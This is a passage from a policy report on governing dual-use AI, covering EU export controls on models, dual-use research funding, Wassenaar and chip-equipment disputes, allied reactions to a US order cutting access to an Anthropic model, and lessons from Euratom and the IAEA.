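Neither the common list nor the national lists mention general-purpose AI models as a category. Officials therefore have to fit each model into older definitions and may treat it as software or as technology, according to Kolja Brockmann's analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Export law normally controls software if it appears on a list or if somebody has "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. It controls technology, meaning the specific information needed to make or use a product, if a listed item could not reach the performance that makes it subject to control without that information.

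A general-purpose model usually meets neither test because its developer did not design it for any one item. The common list includes software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. A model that writes both exploits and hospital letters is probably not specially designed for this. The case for control is much stronger if a company trains a copy of the model on thousands of working exploits and sells it for break-ins. Brockmann suggests looking at this kind of evidence, since developers reveal their intentions when they choose and label training data. If a developer adapts a model for a weapon, the model may move from the dual-use list to the separate list of military goods, on which national governments also decide.

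The way a developer supplies the model matters too:

- **Published weights.** The exemption for publicly available software means that a company can usually publish an open-weight model without a licence.
- **Private weights.** Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. A company that sends controlled weights to a customer in Brazil therefore needs a licence, just as if it had shipped a disk.
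- **Cloud access.** The Regulation's definition of export includes making software or technology "available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU. This clearly covers a file that foreign users can download. It is less clear whether it covers a user who sends questions to a model and never receives a copy.

The argument about cloud access resembles the American dispute over Fable 5, but the EU has no equivalent of the deemed-export rule. If a Canadian engineer reads controlled source code in Paris, that is not in itself an export from France. The EU does control some technical help to visiting residents of other countries, if it concerns the uses covered by the military and weapons catch-all. Lutnick's order cut off foreign colleagues. A rule based on destination avoids this, but it does not cover knowledge that they take home.

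Brockmann found that governments differ in how strictly they apply the "specially designed" test, and that many are unsure how the rules apply to AI. Authorities also have trouble detecting electronic transfers, which never pass through customs. He recommends that states publish their interpretations and consider new list entries for particular uses, such as facial recognition, rather than cover every widely useful model. These steps would make decisions more consistent, but a list of uses would probably not cover a model that gained a dangerous capability from general training.

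### Paying for research with two uses

The EU authorises dual-use AI mainly through funding. For decades it kept civilian and military research apart. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only projects that focus exclusively on civilian uses, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military ones. The EU treaty bars the ordinary budget from paying for military operations, but the EU can still support defence research and industry.

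The separation is now weakening. A SIPRI analysis of research funding describes a move towards "dual-use by design", in which researchers plan for both civilian and military applications from the start. Regulation 2025/2653, adopted in December 2025, let the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which funds young technology companies, invest in defence and dual-use start-ups. It also made support for dual-use work an aim of the Digital Europe Programme, which covers AI, supercomputing and cyber security. The Commission has proposed that the next Horizon programme, for 2028 to 2034, also support dual-use projects.

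National governments have made similar changes. In 2024, the Swedish armed forces and the innovation agency Vinnova jointly called for projects linking universities and civilian companies with the military. The Dutch defence ministry funds dual-use companies that grow out of universities. In Germany, most universities have "civil clauses", commitments to do only peaceful research. A Bavarian court case that ended in March 2026 left the state free to ban these clauses but not to force universities to work with the military.

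Supporters of aligning civilian research with the Defence Fund expect it to make better use of public money. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments* argues for this alignment, together with ethics and safety committees that have clear systems for reporting incidents. The argument has some force for AI, because a team that learns to find flaws in hospital software has learned most of what it needs to find them in an army's logistics software. Paying two teams to do this separately would be wasteful.

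The SIPRI analysis finds five problems for export control. A hypothetical university laboratory that gets an EU grant to build a flaw-finding model would meet most of them:

1. **Two meanings.** The laboratory's project is "dual-use" in the funding rules, but this does not put its model on the export list. Researchers could wrongly assume that they need a licence for everything, or that the grant has already settled the matter.
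2. **Basic research.** The EU exempts basic scientific research from export control. Guidance suggests using a nine-level scale of technical maturity, on which work at levels 1 and 2 is mostly exempt. That test works less well if researchers have planned for military use since level 1.
3. **More exporters.** If the laboratory's staff start a small company, licensing officials may not know that it exists, and the company may not know that it is an exporter.
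4. **Separate offices.** The agency that awards the grant may know little about export control. It could ask about exports in its application form or require the laboratory to have a compliance programme.
5. **Overlapping rules.** Governments also issue guidance on research security, most of it not legally binding, to protect universities from theft and unwanted influence. Officials need to decide which risks call for a licence and which for advice.

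Universities struggle with the existing controls. Héau (2025), a researcher at SIPRI, warns that additional research-security requirements could make this worse. She recommends more training on both sets of rules and better control of electronic transfers.

The EU can now fund dual-use work centrally, while licensing remains national. If laboratories in Sweden, Spain and Poland build a model together, they can usually share it among themselves without a licence, because most dual-use items move freely inside the EU, but each laboratory applies to its own government before sending the model outside the EU. The Commission could narrow this gap between funding and licensing by requiring grant partners to agree on who may have the model and to tell one another about any refused licence. It would not need any new power over defence, because it can set conditions on its own grants.

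### Euratom's powers and its military exception

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) shows how much authority member states can give a central body while keeping their weapons outside its control. Six states signed its founding treaty in 1957. Euratom now has the same members as the EU but remains legally separate, and the Commission carries out much of its work.

Euratom has powers over supply that the EU lacks for AI. Its Supply Agency has the first right to buy nuclear materials produced in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for them. In practice, power companies negotiate most contracts themselves and send them to the agency for approval. Euratom also formally owns civilian enriched uranium and plutonium, though companies may use what they have lawfully acquired.

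The Commission checks that companies do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared. Companies must keep records of the material, and inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people connected with it. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can withdraw its material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel manufacturer, under administration. The AI Office does not have comparable constant access to developers' machines.

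Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, none of these inspections cover material that a state is specially processing for defence needs, or that it has then placed in a military establishment under an operational plan. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, two years after the treaty took effect, and did not have to leave Euratom. In 2005 the Court of Justice held that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy, and rejected the Commission's attempt to apply Euratom's rules on radioactive waste to a British military reactor.

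Euratom's military exception works because officials can weigh uranium and record when it enters a weapons programme. They can't do this with a model's weights, since an army can copy them without removing anything from civilian use. Computing power is better suited to this kind of accounting because, as CFG points out, chips are physical and easier to trace than data, algorithms or models. A European body could buy computing time, give some to hospitals and software maintainers, and inspect large civilian data centres to see how they use the rest. It would still need a way to tell what users are running on the chips, and governments would probably demand an exception for military data centres.

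### Central decisions against national discretion

Member states are unlikely to let the Commission grant or refuse export licences. Bromley, Béraud-Sudreau and Maletta, researchers with SIPRI experience, find that governments strongly oppose any big change that would take away their final say. The researchers propose a policy forum where officials could discuss sensitive exports and connect EU rules without giving up national powers. The Commission suggested something similar in a January 2024 white paper. Such a forum could have shown Greek officials what their neighbours thought of the Predator spyware, but Greece could still have granted the licence.

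There are good reasons for national discretion. Intelligence services may share a secret about a buyer with their own government but not with 26 others. Voters can hold that government responsible if an export strengthens an enemy. States also face different security situations. Estonia borders Russia and is in NATO, while Ireland is outside the alliance. The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines show that one government can act faster than the EU.

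These reasons apply much more to military use than to testing. Hospitals in Estonia and Ireland face nearly the same danger from a model that breaks into networks. If 27 governments each measured that danger, they would compete for the same few experts and might give developers 27 different answers. The AI Office could test a model once and share the results with every government, including its defence ministry. Each state would still decide whether its army should use the model.

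Export lists fall between national and EU responsibility. A dangerous export may do most of its harm in a state that had no say in the licence, which is an argument for common rules. Finabel (2025), a research body for European armies, warns against both fragmentation and over-regulation. One possible compromise would make any new national control apply across the EU for six months, unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it. In 2024, this would have closed the gap between states that controlled exports of quantum computers and those that did not, while the Commission prepared a permanent rule. A government could also use the system to burden its competitors' exports, so any government introducing a control should have to publish its reasons as far as secrecy allows. Because export control is trade policy, the EU could adopt this change by majority.

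The hardest information to share would be what armies learn from using these models. If a military team found a new way around a model's safeguards, the AI Office would need to know, because criminals might find it too. But EU law lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, so the Commission could not make governments report the flaw. It could offer them secure channels and let them report the flaw without revealing how they found it.

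## How do differences between states limit joint controls?

A buyer whom one country turns away can often go to another, so governments try to restrict dangerous products together. The European Union can pass a binding export law by majority. Wider groups of states usually need every member's agreement, and even close allies often fail to reach it. Some states see less of a threat than others or have more business to lose, some lack the legal power to act, and some distrust the state leading the effort.

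### Four reasons why allies disagree

Western governments have disagreed about the threat from Russia. The EU widened its arms embargoes on Russia and Belarus in 2025, but SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that Western governments coordinated their embargoes on Russia less closely that year because American policy had changed. The new American president wanted a different relationship with Moscow, even though Russia was still fighting in Ukraine.

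The United States and the Netherlands disagree over restricting sales of chip-making machines to China because of the commercial cost. The Dutch company ASML made 29.1% of its net sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). American toolmakers already work under strict American controls, so a matching Dutch ban would make competition fairer for them, but the Netherlands would lose part of a large market.

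Differences in legal powers delayed European controls on quantum computers. The US Commerce Department added quantum computers to its control list in September 2024 on its own authority. The European Commission can add an item to the EU's common list only to reflect an international commitment that the member states have accepted, as National Law Review's *EU export control list update* explains. Russia was reportedly blocking such commitments, so the Commission could not add quantum computers. The member states eventually accepted the commitments without Russia, and the common list covered quantum computers from November 2025.

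Distrust of the leading state, the United States, was the main problem for joint controls in June 2026. The European Commission agreed with the United States that the newest AI models raised serious cyber-security concerns. But after the US Commerce Department cut off European users' access to Fable 5, the Commission concluded that Europe should depend less on American technology.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Money can make up for lost sales, and a parliament can grant a missing legal power. Shared intelligence sometimes changes a government's view of a threat. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, recounts that during Trump's first term American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment about an advanced ASML machine bound for China, and the export licence lapsed. Distrust is harder to fix, because a government that doubts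 another's promises will also doubt its reassurances.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main forum for joint controls on dual-use goods. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc and let any member block another's export. By 1993 governments were trying to open the world market in high technology to Russia, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar. The arrangement now has 42 members, including Ukraine, India, Turkey and every EU state except Cyprus. China, Israel and Taiwan are not members.

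The members agree on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, software and technology. Each government writes the lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. Members tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but none can veto another's sale.

Members can change the lists only by consensus. They hold one plenary meeting a year, and adding an entry can take up to three years, according to an analysis that CFISS republished.

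Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can agree on a control and still adopt different rules at home. In December 2013 they agreed to control tools for intrusion software. The EU added these tools to its control list within about a year. American officials published a draft rule in 2015, but security researchers protested that it would stop them from sharing details of software flaws across borders. The members added exemptions for that work in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in March 2022. Any control on AI models that find software flaws would raise the same objection.

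Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to veto Wassenaar Arrangement controls that would keep technology from its own army. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several additions to the control lists. Outsiders can't check the details because, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the members' discussions are confidential. The published results are modest. In 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). A new entry for the weights of frontier models would also need Russia's consent.

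Like-minded states responded by writing parallel national lists. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom among them. In September 2025 the Commission added many of these controls to the common EU list. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that this was the Commission's first such step without international consensus since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

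The EU extended these controls on 20 November 2026. They had covered chips with a total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. They now also cover data-centre chips rated from 1,600 to 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre reaches 5.92, the threshold that American officials adopted in October 2023. Parallel lists can therefore bring national rules closer together, but the EU adopted this threshold three years after the US.

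### Chip-making machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. Chinese factories could still buy from the Dutch company ASML and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron, so American officials spent months persuading both governments to act. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with a different list, though neither rule named China.

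Chinese buyers used the interval to buy machines from ASML. China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, although some of these sales were old orders that ASML was only then able to fill.

Washington also applied its own law to foreign machines. In 2023 it began requiring American licences for two older ASML models because they contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its controls and took over the licensing of both. Three months later the US Commerce Department extended its rules to more equipment made abroad with American technology, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own. Threats and concessions had brought the three countries close to a common policy.

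The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would leave less room for bargaining. Under the Senate version, American officials would have 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to persuade allies to match American restrictions. The Commerce Department would then have to impose controls on foreign equipment itself. The bill covers more of the machines that print chips with deep ultraviolet light, an older technique than the one used in the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML has never sent to China. It would also restrict repairs and software updates for machines already in Chinese factories.

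The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's own controls as "effective" and said there was "no leakage" (Euronews, 2026, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*).

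By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which had yet to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a late concession would let companies service restricted machines with American permission, where the earlier text would have banned the work.

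The bill's sponsors make a good argument that an American ban does little to a Chinese factory that can buy a comparable Dutch or Japanese machine. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replies that further limits would make Chinese companies develop rival machines faster. His company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, and it would mean that controls can gradually become less effective by encouraging China to develop substitutes.

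The United States has also weakened its case by allowing American chip sales to China. The Trump administration permitted case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to Chinese customers, though Nvidia says it has stopped selling the chip there. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October. Dutch officials can reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling older machines to China while Nvidia sells older chips there.

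### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy them almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in effect shut out. The rule limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, though approved companies could get more.

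The rule also covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company needed a licence to send these weights abroad, unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 favoured places and met certain conditions. Officials would normally refuse the licence. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were exempt. This exemption makes sense because a buyer who can download a better model gains little from the closed one.

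The grouping divided existing alliances. Only 10 of the EU's 27 states were in the favoured group, and 19 of NATO's 32 members were outside it, including Poland and the Baltic states. Polish ministers protested. Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A chip could move freely from France to Poland under EU single-market rules but would have fallen under an American limit on arrival.

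Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply with the rule, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Officials then dealt with buyers largely country by country.

Congress was preparing narrower bills on hardware by December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. When Lutnick wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, he had no general control on model weights to use, so he wrote to Anthropic. His letter made no exception for the 18 allies and partners that the withdrawn rule had favoured.

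### What NATO can decide

Members of NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 European states, discuss a text until none of them objects. There is no voting procedure. The secretary general often circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft takes effect if no government objects in time. A government can therefore accept a decision without openly supporting it.

NATO members have been able to agree on shared principles for AI. In 2021 they adopted a strategy that calls for lawful use and human responsibility, and they revised it in 2024. They also agree on technical standards so that their systems can exchange data. NATO buys equipment for its own commands, including Maven Smart System, an AI-supported targeting and planning system that it bought from the American company Palantir in 2025.

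National governments control their own forces and purchases, and NATO cannot license a model, stop an export or order a member's army to use a particular system. The Pentagon did not need NATO's consent to exclude Anthropic from defence contracts in 2026, and no ally had to do the same. The allies could still jointly test a model for use at NATO headquarters and share the results.

### How allies responded to the June order

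The day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the shutdown underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty" (quoted in El Periódico, *La Comisión Europea reivindica la "soberanía tecnológica" tras la orden de EEUU*, 2026). He added that the Commission was still talking to allies about the risks of advanced models. Earlier that month, the Commission had proposed laws to support European cloud companies and secure chip supplies.

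On 14 June Regnier said that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. He accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but said they were also valuable for cyber defence. The next day Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She and Šefčovič had made the same point about the diffusion rule 17 months earlier.

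Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said during a visit to Ireland that the episode showed what could happen when countries relied too heavily on a few models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *UE sobre veto de EUA a estrangeiros em IA*. Neither he nor the Commission threatened retaliation in these statements, but both objected to how Washington treated its partners and drew conclusions about their own dependence.

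The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collected statements from European researchers, who disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States and wanted governments to secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, pointed out that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

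Röttger and Geiping are probably right that European distrust will not produce a rival to Mythos in the next few years. Over a longer period, though, every sudden shutdown strengthens the case for funding one, and each new supplier adds a government that Washington must persuade the next time it wants a joint restriction.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

A simple calculation shows why large groups struggle to agree unanimously. Suppose that each of n members accepts a proposed control with probability p, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all accept is

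pⁿ

Even a proposal that each member is 95% likely to accept will usually fail.

| Group | Members | Chance that all agree if p = 95% | p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 25% | 97.5% |
| NATO | 32 | 19% | 97.9% |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | 12% | 98.4% |

Governments don't decide independently. They read the same intelligence, talk before meetings and watch what their allies do. EEAS counts 26 EU states among Wassenaar's 42 members. If those 26 acted as one member, there would be 17 independent decisions, and with a 95% chance of acceptance in each, the chance of agreement would rise to 42%. If all 42 governments always made the same decision, it would be 95%.

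A determined opponent makes agreement much less likely. If 41 members each have a 95% chance of accepting a proposal and the last has only a 10% chance, the chance that all of them agree falls to about 1.2%. A group's composition can therefore matter more than its size. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, has 43 members and also works by consensus, but Russia and China are not among them. It recently tightened its control on automated DNA synthesisers, machines that build genetic material. The control now covers machines that can make chains of more than 500 bases, the units of DNA, down from more than 1,500.

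The Missile Technology Control Regime, which includes Russia, held no plenary meeting in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. Existing members have also long blocked nine EU states from joining. A consensus rule can therefore prevent a group from choosing officers and admitting members, as well as from agreeing on controls.

Negotiators also rewrite a proposal until it can pass. This makes agreement more likely than the formula suggests, but the agreed text may be weak, so the share of proposals that pass is a poor measure of what a group can do.

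Side payments can persuade a state to accept a control it would otherwise veto. Suppose ten states would each gain 20 from a control, in any common unit, but one of them has an exporter that would lose 100. The group would gain 100 overall, but that state would lose 80 and veto the control. If each of the other nine gives it 10, every state ends up 10 better off. The side payment could be money, a defence contract, access to a restricted model or an exemption for existing customers.

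When a joint decision needs every state's consent, one state can hold out for concessions, as Sweden's entry into NATO suggests. Every ally had to ratify it. Turkey did so in January 2024, and within days the United States approved a long-delayed sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. Hungary ratified in February, days after it agreed to buy four fighters from Sweden. Both governments had other demands too, but the timing strongly suggests that the aircraft deals helped secure ratification.

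Members can also block one measure to gain something elsewhere. In 2026 Hungary stalled an EU sanctions package against Russia and a loan to Ukraine, complaining that Ukraine was slow to repair an oil pipeline. By the time the EU approved both in April, the pipeline was working again and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had lost an election, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). It's hard to tell how much each event contributed to the approval. The case still shows the weakness of side payments, because a government that knows it will be offered one has a reason to exaggerate its objections.

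### One supplier outside the agreement

A restriction can fail even when every participant follows it. Suppose five companies in five countries can supply a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and four of the governments forbid sales to unvetted users. If the fifth company sells a model that is almost as good, an attacker can use that one and lose only a little capability.

Trusted access, by contrast, does not need every company to take part. A hospital that gets a good model from one company can scan its software and repair the flaws it finds, even if the other four refuse. If the outside supplier makes attackers stronger, the hospital's access becomes more valuable.

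If each of the five governments independently has a 90% chance of joining an agreement, the chance that all five join a restriction is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one joins a trusted-access programme is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this difference in 1983. Some shared benefits depend on the best contributor, while others depend on the weakest, as the protection from a sea wall depends on its lowest section.

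A state needs others to join its controls on a product only if the product has close substitutes. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines have none, so the Netherlands can restrict them without other states. AI models are easier to replace, because open-weight models may be only a few months behind the frontier.

A joint restriction on a model should end when a close substitute appears, because after that it mainly burdens honest users. Outside suppliers can't undo trusted access, but the leading supplier's government can, as the Commerce Department did when it cut off Glasswing's foreign partners.

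### Alternatives to unanimity

Majority voting would stop a single state from blocking a control. If each of the 27 EU states independently had a 60% chance of accepting a proposal, at least the required 15 would accept it about three times in four, leaving aside the separate population requirement. All 27 would accept it about once in a million times. Outvoted EU states comply because they have accepted a court and binding treaties. Wassenaar has neither, so an outvoted member could ignore the result. Its members would also have to agree unanimously to adopt majority voting.

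Small coalitions need less institutional structure. Western officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024). Such a group loses some information, and it loses some legitimacy because states outside it may see it as a rich countries' cartel. However, it can cover most of a market if it includes the main suppliers. Three governments are nearly enough for chip-making equipment, but a coalition on frontier models without China would leave out the developers of some of the strongest open-weight models.

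SIPRI notes that states made no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes in 2025, even while they worked around them. Keeping the regimes is sensible because their lists still restrict thousands of products, and governments can control new technology through a coalition without giving them up.

Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rules but accepts another's checks as good enough. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on items such as quantum computers. The EU has a general authorisation for many exports to close partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Every participant consents, and exporters avoid a second review. However, a dishonest buyer may apply to whichever government checks least carefully.

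Mutual recognition would suit trusted access well. A German cyber-security agency could vet German hospitals, and the United States could let Anthropic serve them without vetting them again. Governments would need common standards for vetting, a shared list of refused applicants and the right to inspect one another's checks. They would also need to promise not to cut off vetted users without notice except in an emergency, and the Fable 5 order gave Europeans a reason to want that promise in writing.

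Extraterritorial controls apply most widely and need the least consent from other states. The United States can restrict sales of foreign machines that contain American parts or software, and a company that ignores these controls risks losing the American market. This is faster than negotiation and can close a gap that an ally refuses to close. But it also gives foreign companies a reason to remove American parts from their products and allies less reason to share information. If the MATCH Act passes, its first test will be whether the Dutch government tightens its own rules within 150 days or leaves Washington to enforce American rules on ASML.

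## Could an international agency grant access and enforce limits?

An international agency could offer governments access to powerful AI models if they accepted limits and let inspectors verify compliance. Governments made a similar bargain over nuclear energy, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the inspector. The IAEA has exposed serious violations, but it depends on powerful states to punish them. An earlier American plan to give an international body much more power failed within months.

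### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In March 1946 a committee of American officials and scientists proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence from the authority. The committee did not trust inspection alone, because a country with its own plants could switch them from making fuel to making bomb material. If the authority were the only body legally allowed to run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would be a clear warning.

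Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy all atomic bombs and then work out the controls, and that the veto stay.

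A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each side had asked the other to take the greater risk. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet leaders would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their lead before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Historians still disagree about whether either government really wanted an agreement. Any plan to put frontier models under international control would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first.

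### How the IAEA works

Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the IAEA, the first international nuclear authority. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953. Röhrlich thinks he wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable and shape the new world order.

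The IAEA opened in 1957 with a dual mandate. Under Article II of its statute, it must try to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" (quoted in Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. The agency trains scientists, supplies equipment and advises governments on uses of nuclear technology such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. It does not own the world's uranium or license reactors.

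Its nuclear safeguards, the checks on whether anyone is diverting material to weapons, resemble a financial audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with the material itself, using seals, cameras and samples. For any period they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

If the result is within measurement error of zero, probably nobody has removed anything. Inspectors aim to notice in time if about 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

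The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, widened the bargain. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy and could expect help with it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

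The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves much military activity uninspected. The five nuclear-weapon states open only the civilian sites they choose to inspectors. Other members can withdraw nuclear material from inspection to use it for non-explosive military purposes, such as fuelling submarine reactors.

If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's Board of Governors decides what to do. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that 13 of its 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the wider membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. No state has a veto on the board. The board can stop the agency's aid, recommend that the full membership suspend a state's rights, and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. However, any of the Council's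 five permanent members can still block those measures, and so protect itself or friendly states, by using the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### What inspectors missed, found and could not compel

Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and they reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope used in bombs. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they did not routinely check. The accounts of declared material balanced because the secret programme used very little of it.

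After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to open any site the inspectors named. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of an IAEA team that was photographing lorries carrying enrichment equipment away. Later that year inspectors found documents on nuclear weapon design. They had these powers because Iraq had lost a war, and an AI agency could not count on gaining them that way. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors milder powers to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but only in states that choose to accept it.

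An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors then confirmed violations, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for relief from those sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it later exceeded them.

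In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them nine days after that. Inspectors then lost track of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade. For years they had reported reliably to other governments on Iran's declared stock, but they could not make Iran or the United States keep to the 2015 nuclear deal.

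Routine inspections missed the secret programmes in both countries. One came to light because of a war, and the other because dissidents revealed it. An AI agency would therefore need ways to use intelligence reports and protect whistleblowers, as well as a right to visit the data centres that governments declare.

### Does promoting a technology help to control it?

In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, Law and Ho (2023) ask what AI governance can learn from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and controls nuclear technology. They cite a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that states that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The aid may have made a bomb easier to build, but governments that already wanted one also had good reason to ask for the aid.

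The IAEA's dual mandate differs from the one that troubled the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission had to judge the safety of an industry it was under pressure to expand. The IAEA promotes nuclear technology partly because most states would have little reason to admit inspectors if they got nothing in return.

An AI agency might be able to share benefits more safely than the IAEA can. An engineer trained through the IAEA keeps what she has learned, and a government can keep a research reactor after it expels the inspectors. If an AI agency paid for hospitals or software maintainers to use a model on a company's servers, the company could log what they did and stop the service.

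### Five agreements and their lessons

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA with four other arrangements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear forces, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They drew five lessons:

1. **Verification.** An agreement needs inspections or some other check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.
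2. **Shared power.** Agreements tend to give technically advanced states extra weight while reserving places for every region, as the IAEA's board does.
3. **Secrets.** Closer inspection can expose commercial or military information. The United States rejected a proposed check on biological weapons partly to protect companies' information.
4. **Change.** An agency needs technical experts who can adapt its rules to new developments.
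5. **Benefits.** States are more willing to join if they get something. The OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry.

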